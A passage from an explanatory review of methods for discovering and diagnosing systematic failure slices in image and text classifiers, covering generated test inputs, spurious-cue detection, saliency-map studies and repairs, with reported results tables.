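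On the grey photographs, the other searches also found nearly twice as many errors as expected. The model's accuracy had fallen from 98% to 81% and it was generally overconfident, so almost any choice of images would have exposed the problem.

The search returns individual errors without describing the slice they belong to. The first six errors on cats and dogs showed dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which is consistent with training data that contained no black cats. But a person had to notice this pattern, and six errors cannot show how often the model fails on light-coloured dogs. The falling ratio suggests the method is best at finding the first few errors, which a tester can then investigate by other means.

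### Labelling membership of a slice

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, the inputs are comments that already have class labels, and a person answers a limited number of questions about which comments belong to a slice. A small classifier learns from these answers to recognise the other members. Asking the person about the comments whose membership the small classifier predicts with the least confidence usually works best.

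The experiments used a public collection of online comments and two kinds of embedding from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One kind was taken directly from a late layer, and the other came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the layer's activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The table shows the best results for a slice called "disagree", which is based on readers' reactions to the comments.

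| Embedding | Membership classifier | Labels used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer | Small neural network | 250 | 85.8% |
| Layer | Linear | 3,500 | 81.0% |
| Sparse features | Small neural network | 1,460 | 82.2% |
| Sparse features | Linear | 1,000 | 83.0% |

The best result used only 2% of the 12,504 available labels, but it required careful tuning, which is hard with so few labels. The team picked it because it had the highest test accuracy of many configurations, so a new user should expect somewhat lower accuracy. Comments about women or Christians were easier to recognise, probably because they share words, and a few hundred labels were enough. With the linear classifier, results for "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

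These accuracies measure only how well the program recognises members of a slice. A tester would still have to check whether a toxicity detector does badly on that slice, and mistakes about membership would make the result less reliable in the same way that wrong tags do.

### Regions in a generative model

If the inputs of interest are too rare to collect, labelling more data cannot help, but testers can generate them. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder $q$ compresses an image into a latent code, a list of 10 or 15 numbers in these experiments, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Small changes to the code produce plausible variations of the image, such as a thinner 6.

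Defuse encodes each training image, adds a little random noise to the code, decodes it and runs the classifier on the result. It keeps the image if the prediction differs from the original label. It then clusters the codes of these suspected errors, using a method that chooses the number of clusters itself. The goal is to find what the team calls a misclassification region, a ball in the space of codes,

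$$\{x : \lVert q(x) - z' \rVert < \epsilon\},$$

in which the classifier is wrong on more than a share $\rho$ of the images. The team set $\rho$ to one half. To check a cluster of digits, five crowdworkers labelled each of ten images generated from it. The researchers judged the traffic signs themselves.

| Data | Regions | Accuracy on test set | Accuracy in regions | Test set after retraining | Regions after retraining |
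| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 98.3% | 29.1% | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| House numbers | 6 | 93.2% | 31.2% | 92.8% | 99.9% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 98.7% | 27.8% | 97.7% | 85.6% |

One region held 50 km/h signs that the classifier read as 80 km/h. Accuracy inside the regions is low partly by definition, because the team kept only clusters that the classifier mostly got wrong. The images used to measure the gains from retraining came from the same generator and the same regions as the new training images, which makes those gains less impressive. Nobody measured whether the retrained classifiers did better on real signs or digits of these kinds.

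Some of the images may have had no clear correct label. For house-number images generated inside the regions, an average of 67% of crowdworkers agreed with the majority label, compared with 83% for other generated images. If people cannot agree whether a blurred digit is a 5 or a 6, a classifier that differs from the majority has not clearly made a mistake.

Le Coz and colleagues looked for directions in a generative model's latent space instead of regions. Their generator, StyleGAN2, builds an image from a long list of style values $s$. For each value $s_j$, they calculated how the classifier's score for the true class $y$ responds to a small change, averaged over many generated images:

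$$g_j = \text{average of } \frac{\partial\, C_y(G(s))}{\partial s_j},$$

where $G$ is the generator and $C_y$ the score. Values with a large $g_j$ have the most influence on whether the classifier succeeds. This calculation needs the classifier's weights, unlike Defuse.

They applied the method to handwritten digits, half of them with added blur and noise. Changing the most influential values added noise, faded the digit, hid parts of it or bent its shape. Starting from an average digit, they changed one value at a time until the classifier's confidence in the true class fell to 0.5. This usually took heavy noise or distortion for the digit 4. But some of the changes to the digit 3 turned it into an 8, a 1 or a 5, so the classifier was right to change its answer and the label was wrong. A generated image's intended label is correct only if the change has not altered the class, which the program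 cannot check itself.

### Generating images from captions

Text-to-image models let a tester request a condition in words. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built a search around this. It starts with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measures how often a classifier fails on the resulting images. A captioning model describes the failures, and the image generator produces new pictures from each caption. The search looks for a description $z$ that makes errors on class $y$ more likely:

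$$P(\text{error} \mid z, y) > P(\text{error} \mid y).$$

Finally, a program shortens the caption by testing each sentence separately and dropping adjectives. For example, it shortened "It is on a yellow flower" to "it is on a flower".

The new pictures solve the problem of the zebras with people because they include images that fit the caption and that the classifier classifies correctly.

The team tested a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, on three classes. For each one, they chose a particular wrong answer to investigate.

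| Class and added description | Any error, before and after | Wrong answer investigated | Its rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% → 1.73% |

ImageNet's 50 validation images per class could hardly have revealed these patterns. The team generated 9.1 million images of cats to measure the first rate for snow leopards. A green background made the snow leopard mistake 14 times as likely, but it still happened in only about one image in 31,000.

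To check that the failures were not specific to one image generator, Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with DALL·E 2. The classifier mistook 9 of 30 flies on flowers for bees, but none of 30 ordinary flies. On real photographs from Google Images, mistakes also increased, from 0 to 2 in 30 for bees and from 0 to 4 in 30 for fences, but these numbers are very small. If flowers made no difference, both bee mistakes would still fall among the flower photographs about a quarter of the time.

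The absolute error rates on generated images do not carry over to real images. The classifier failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in ImageNet's photographs, but on less than 1% of each in images generated from the plain prompts. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical, conservative pictures than people take.

The generator also makes mistakes. In a separate check, it drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is higher than any baseline error rate in the table. Some apparent failures may therefore be the classifier correctly labelling an image that doesn't match its prompt. For example, a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced the lemon but no saltshaker. Longer descriptions give the generator more chances to make mistakes, so part of an increase in errors could come from the generator. The generator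 is also biased. About 9% of the crayfish it drew were blue, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 real crayfish.

The search also missed a stronger pattern than the one it found. When the researchers generated images of Persian cats in snow, the overall error rate reached 8.15%, and the snow leopard mistake was five times as common as with a green background. Snow had rarely appeared in the images from the plain prompt, so few captions could have mentioned it. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, 2023) addresses this by fixing a list of conditions in advance and generating images that cover their combinations almost evenly. This makes rare combinations easier to find, but only when their conditions are on the list.

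### Searches that learn from the answers

A search can also learn from the tested model's answers which conditions cause errors. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a high reward. The program chose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation for an image, and received a higher reward when an ImageNet classifier was confidently wrong.

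Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, extended the approach to models that answer written questions about images. The images were 1,000 real photographs from COCO, so the search generated only the questions. One model wrote them, the tested model answered, and a third model judged the result. Apart from scaling factors, the reward for a question is

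$$R = (\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C) - (1-V).$$

$V$ is 1 if the question is valid, meaning it is grammatical, asks one thing, requires the image and has a clear answer. $C$ is 1 if the tested model answers correctly. The two $\delta$ terms reward variety. The first is higher when the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same image, and the second is higher when few earlier questions began with the same two words. A valid question that the model gets wrong might score 0.3 for meaning and 0.2 for wording, 0.5 in total. A valid question that the model answers correctly scores 0, and an invalid question loses a point.

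The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that served as both questioner and tested model. ConMe is an earlier method that bases new questions on the model's first answers but does not train the questioner.

| Questioner | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Skills covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 107 |
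| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |
| The same, without rewards for variety | 89.7% | 66.7% | 108 |

Without the rewards for variety, the questioner found the most failures but kept using the same few types of question, such as "How many...". A tester can therefore learn less about the model from a search that maximises the rate of failures found.

The training also changed the questions, from short ones to ones that described objects indirectly, for example by asking about a traffic light to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. Few people would ask a question that way, and a model that fails on it may do well on the questions its users ask. Other findings seem closer to ordinary use. In tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, each model got about half or more of the questions about reading signs wrong. The largest model got 12% of the questions about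 fine differences wrong, compared with 58% for the smallest.

Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the final results. People agreed with 80% of its judgements about whether a question was valid and 75% about whether an answer was correct. Random mistakes by the judge would not explain why the trained questioner did better than the untrained one. But the trained questioner wrote more complicated questions, and if the judge made more mistakes on those, the measured difference between the two could be too large or too small.

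### Changing one thing at a time

With generated inputs, a tester can add a flower to an image of a fly, change nothing else, and attribute any change in the prediction to the flower. Collected photographs do not allow this. Real flies on flowers may also differ from other flies in species, size and lighting, so a higher error rate among them does not prove that the flower causes the errors.

Changing the prompt does not quite achieve this, because the generator draws a new fly each time. The generator learned from web pictures, in which insects on flowers are often bees, so asking for a flower may also make the fly look more like a bee. Pasting the same cut-out fly onto different backgrounds comes closer, because the fly stays the same. The tester should also edit the control images, so that both sets contain traces of editing, and have a person confirm that the labels are still correct.

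With such controls, generated edits can reveal real weaknesses. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) edited the content of images and concluded that accuracy fell because of the edits, not because the images were synthetic. It used six models to help pick the hardest edits. Edits commonly rejected at this step raised the accuracy of other models, which would be surprising if every synthetic image were harder.

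Without controls, using synthetic images can make a test easier or harder. Wiles and colleagues found synthetic images much easier than real ones. *What's in Common?* (2025) found them generally harder for models that compare objects across scenes, perhaps because the synthetic images included odd backgrounds and sizes, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control.

Images from recent generators still differ from real photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated 10,400 ImageNet photographs with each of four recent generators, and a neural network could easily tell the copies from the originals, even though many of the copies looked real to people. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained classifiers entirely on generated images. One trained on images from the generator Qwen was 97.9% accurate on new images from Qwen but 9.9% accurate on real photographs.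 This case is extreme, because classifiers under test have normally been trained on real data, but it shows that accuracy on generated images may be a poor guide to accuracy on real ones.

### From a search to a failure rate in use

A search chooses inputs on which the model is likely to fail, so the failure rate among them is not the rate that users will experience. Finding 25 errors in 100 chosen inputs does not mean the model's accuracy is 75%. Changing the questioner's reward raised the vision–language model's rate of wrong answers from 47.6% to 66.7%, although the tested model was the same.

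A classifier's error rate in use also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a classifier fails on 4.11% of flies on flowers and 0.48% of flies elsewhere. Its overall error rate is 0.52% if 1% of the flies it classifies are on flowers, and 2.3% if half are. Sagar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose detector fails equally in snow and rain, where only the failures in rain matter in a tropical city.

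A tester cannot estimate these frequencies from generated inputs, as the blue crayfish example shows. Estimating them requires randomly sampling inputs from the place where the model will be used and counting how many fit the description. Labelling the inputs that fit then gives the model's error rate on them. Searching the web for new pictures, as Gao and colleagues did, takes less work. It can confirm that a weakness exists in real images, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter it.

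## What a located failure reveals about an unreadable model

A search can find a weak slice, but explaining why the model fails there takes more evidence. The table lists three claims about a slice, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The model's accuracy is low on this group | Enough labelled members of the group, from data that played no part in finding it |
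| The shared property predicts errors | A comparison of inputs of the same class with and without the property |
| The model uses the property | Predictions that change when the property changes and everything else stays the same |

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the cartons in ImageNet's validation images, compared with 76% of all the images. Cartons may just be hard to recognise, but the team noticed that many training images of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, while none of the validation images of cartons did. They therefore could not use the existing validation images to compare accuracy on cartons with and without the watermark, so they added a transparent watermark to every validation image.

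Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Accuracy on the whole set fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability that the model gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. Some of the overall fall may be because the watermark covers part of each picture, but covering part of a carton would hardly make it easier to recognise. Since nothing else in the images changed, the model must use the watermark to recognise cartons.

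### One gap, several possible causes

Without such an intervention, different causes can look the same. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues lowered accuracy on dolphins by removing training images and on mountains by corrupting labels, and the two gaps were similar. The boundary method of Jain and colleagues returned the same kind of result for a model misled by gender as for models with too few examples of a subclass, and it did not indicate which problem had caused the errors.

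Jain and colleagues found that, among patients without fluid around the lungs, their chest X-ray model made errors about twice as often on front-to-back images. This supports the claim that the type of image predicts errors, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the patient's position. Jain and colleagues say only that it might. Front-to-back images are also less clear and often show sicker patients, so a model that ignored position could still do worse on them.

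The reverse can happen too, when a property predicts the label in the training data but the model doesn't use it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this on models that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To find out whether a model relies on such a pattern, a language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern but keeps the relation between the sentences. A second language model checks that the relation is intact. The test then measures the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label $y$:

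$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited text}) - p(y \mid \text{original text}).$$

If the average change is clearly negative, the model was using the pattern. Nine of ten patterns passed this test for the language model BERT, but only six for RoBERTa, which had trained on the same data. None passed on a separate task, judging whether a text is positive or negative. When a text contained several patterns, the edit usually removed them together, so part of the effect credited to one pattern may come from another.

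For images, testers can make the same kind of comparison using generated pictures that differ in a single attribute. CB-SLICE makes the comparison by switching named concepts on and off.

### Heat maps of influential pixels

A saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most influence a prediction, might reveal what a model uses without any search for weak slices. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models they had trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed the reliance by adding the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if the cue switched more than 85% of these images to its associated class, and as sound if none of the cues switched 10% or more.

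On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map, which marks only the tag, was 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale where identical images score 1 and random ones about 0. But the maps of the model without the fault scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that model ignored the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore blame a faultless model. *Feature salience* (2026) also concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task.

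On images without the tag, three of the four map methods gave noticeably different maps for the faulty and sound models. In practice, though, an engineer has only one model and nothing to compare its maps with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew about the possible cues. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

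| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw maps or concept scores were somewhat less willing to recommend the faulty model, but their median rating was still neutral. Only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. The researchers conclude that explanations can help confirm a visible cue that somebody already suspects. A search for weak slices can lead someone to suspect such a cue.

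*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in the training data of a model that recognises emotions in speech, and the explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In the published example, however, the explanation for a model trained on clean data also gave the cough some importance.

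That test used recordings that contained the cue. Many errors occur because the cue is missing, as when a classifier misses a collapsed lung in a patient who has no chest drain, and a saliency map of that image cannot highlight the absent drain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a coloured patch as a cue for sheep and argues that finding it requires looking at the training images, not just at a saliency map of a misclassified test image.

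### Guessing the wrong label

An explanation of an error should help people predict what the model did. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed crowdworkers an image that a classifier had misclassified, along with the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, made with three methods.

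The maps made people worse at this. In the first experiment, workers with maps were right 73% of the time and those without were right 81% of the time. The second experiment was stricter, using the same 200 images for two separate groups of workers, and accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. The drop was largest when the classifier had confused similar-looking things (from 84% to 66%) or had apparently judged by the background (from 59% to 41%).

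The task may have been unusually easy without maps. The other four options were random ImageNet classes, so the classifier's answer was often the only one that resembled the object. People could choose it without understanding the model, and the maps may have distracted them. Showing five maps at once could also have hidden the benefit of a single good one. Even so, the study provides no evidence that ordinary users can work out an error from a heat map.

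### Predicting failures from internal features

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to represent the internal activity of CLIP's image network as 49,152 features. A small network receives the 300 strongest features and predicts whether CLIP's classification is right. If it predicts an error, it also classifies the image as ordinary, corrupted or adversarially attacked.

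| Images | AUC, FailSAE | AUC, best of four earlier methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.939 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| ImageNet | 0.814 | 0.776 |

This could be a useful warning system, but the four earlier methods do not include the simplest alternative, CLIP's plain confidence. Some of the success may also come from detecting blur, noise and attacks, which make errors more common.

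FailSAE gives a less complete explanation. Of the 1,000 features most often active in correct predictions, 703 responded mainly to particular classes, compared with 586 for errors on ordinary images. CLIP's internal activity therefore contains fewer signs of a definite class when it makes a mistake, which is close to saying that it has not recognised the object. Users cannot learn from this which conditions, such as darkness, to watch for. Many of the features also have no clear meaning. When people checked the 2,458 strongest, they found a consistent class concept in only 25.5%.

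Ma and colleagues also changed the features directly. When CLIP mistook a truck for an automobile, they corrected the answer by setting the features linked to "automobile" to zero. The paper shows this intervention for only one image, and removing the evidence for a wrong answer would tend to change that answer whatever had caused the mistake.

Two other methods look for spurious cues more directly. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a vision transformer for features that strongly influence a class inside the network but rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang and Anzaku, 2025) removes one small piece of the image's representation at a time and measures how much the model relied on pieces outside the object. This reliance depended heavily on the training method, even for networks with the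 same design. A tester still needs labelled images to learn how many errors such a cue causes.

### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a diagnosis of where a model is weak is right, a remedy based on it should improve the model there. Jain and colleagues tested this on their classifier of old and young faces, which did badly on young men and old women. They retrained it with double weight on the training images that their boundary marked as likely errors, and compared the result with that of doubling the weight on every image of a young man or old woman.

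| Training | Accuracy, young men | Accuracy, old women | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 56.8% | 54.2% | 79.5% |
| Double weight on marked images | 59.0% | 56.8% | 79.6% |
| Double weight on the true groups | 60.0% | 56.9% | 79.7% |

The boundary worked nearly as well as the true labels, which is good evidence that it picked out the right images. Both produced only small gains, and accuracy on old men and young women remained at about 90%. Even a correct diagnosis may therefore lead to little improvement, so a small gain is weak evidence against a diagnosis.

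In another experiment, Jain and colleagues generated 100 images per CIFAR-10 class from captions of the hardest cases, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", and retrained the model's last layer on them. This raised accuracy on similar real photographs more than retraining on images from a general caption did. Images generated from captions of easy cases had no such advantage on easy photographs. That suggests the hard-case captions described something specific, though easy cases also leave less room for improvement. Overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%.

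When Bissoto and colleagues retrained their X-ray model to do better on group A10, balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose by about three points. They used the pacemaker labels only for the final test, so the model could not have gained by fitting them. But they compared the retrained model with the original, not with one retrained on a random group of the same size, so the improvement could have come from the training method itself. The team also says its analysis does not establish what causes the gaps.

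Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, ran the missing comparison on text. Their method groups similar texts on which a model makes similar predictions and finds labels that are too rare within a group. A language model then writes new training examples based on the hardest existing ones. The control used random groups instead of the discovered ones. The table gives the score on the worst known subgroup. This score is accuracy for the first three tasks and F1, which combines misses and false alarms, for the other two.

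| Task | Best earlier method | Random groups | Discovered groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business reviews | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| Disaster tweets | 71.5 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Hate speech | 56.7 | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| Names in security documents | 60.1 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| Names in specialised texts | 62.5 | 61.1 | 63.8 |

The discovered groups did better than random ones by 0.9 to 2.7 points, so the grouping matters. On business reviews, however, random groups were enough to beat every earlier method, so the discovered groups account for only part of the improvement there. For the security documents, the discovered groups matched the recorded sources poorly, yet performance on the worst source still improved slightly. A group can therefore help in choosing training examples even if it does not correspond to any known cause of failure.

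A failed repair can also be evidence against a diagnosis. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained their sentiment model to ignore patterns it had not been using, its performance did not improve. By contrast, retraining BERT and RoBERTa on the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on a test designed to defeat one of those patterns, which was to treat sentences with many shared words as equivalent.

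A successful repair supports a diagnosis only to the extent that the repair would have failed if the diagnosis were wrong. Suppose a diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, and the repair would succeed 90% of the time if it is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. Success then raises the chance that the diagnosis is right only to 60%. If the repair counted as a success only when it helped more than adding an equal number of random examples, and its success rate were still 90% under a right diagnosis but only 15% under a wrong one, success would raise the chance to 86%. Some doubt would remain because the new examples differ from the old ones in more than one way. Photographs of white cats on grass, for example, also add outdoor light and different poses, and any of these could explain the improvement.

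### Fixing one cue can strengthen another

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study models with two spurious cues. Each image shows a city or country car on a background, beside another object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. One of the repairs they tested discards training images until the labelled groups are equal in size. The last three columns of the table give the change from ordinary accuracy, in percentage points, when a cue does not match the car.

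| Cues labelled for the repair | Ordinary accuracy | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (no repair) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Correcting for the background worked, but it more than tripled the loss when the object was misleading. A team that tested only the slice it meant to fix would have missed this. The same thing happened on ImageNet, where training on images with altered textures made the model depend more on the carton watermark.

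The first row also shows that the size of a gap is a poor measure of how much a model relies on a cue. Accuracy fell by only 15.3 points when the background was misleading, because the object usually still pointed to the right answer. It fell by 69.2 points when the background and the object were both misleading.

Li and colleagues reduced all three losses to between 2.1 and 5.9 points, with an ordinary accuracy of 96.7%. Their method trains a separate last layer for each kind of cue and combines the results. It needs a list of the cues in advance, which a search for weak slices could help supply. Since a repair can create new weak slices, the tester should repeat the search afterwards.

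### Uses that need no mechanism

Some decisions require only reliable evidence that accuracy is low, without an explanation of why the model fails. In the worked example at the start, the weak slice held 2% of the images and 80 of the 500 errors. If a program can recognise images from that slice, a person could review that 2% and correct up to 16% of all the errors, depending on the person's own error rate.

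Besides such referrals, Bissoto and colleagues suggest monitoring accuracy separately for each weak group and keeping its images as a hard test for later versions of the model. If the type of X-ray view distorts the heart's appearance, staff can take another image. The researchers connect these steps to the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems and monitoring after they go on sale.

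A warning to users also needs a description of the failure, and the tester must check that the description predicts errors on new cases. Collecting more data is worth trying before anyone knows the cause, because the tester can check whether it helped with a new test. Predicting how the model will perform at another hospital is harder, because the tester needs to know what the model uses. If it relies on chest drains, its accuracy will depend on how often and how early that hospital inserts them.

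Trusting a model because a search found no weak slices is dangerous. Even the best method in the COCO experiments missed more than half of the planted failures. A failure can also lie outside the data being searched, as the watermark case shows. A search of ImageNet's validation images might have found that the model did badly on cartons. It could hardly have found that a watermark makes the model mistake a goldfish for a carton, unless enough of those images happened to have watermarks. When Li and colleagues added watermarks to the images, all 19 models in their main comparison did better on cartons and worse overall. Some of these models had trained on billions of images, and one was 88.5% accurate on the ordinary validation set.
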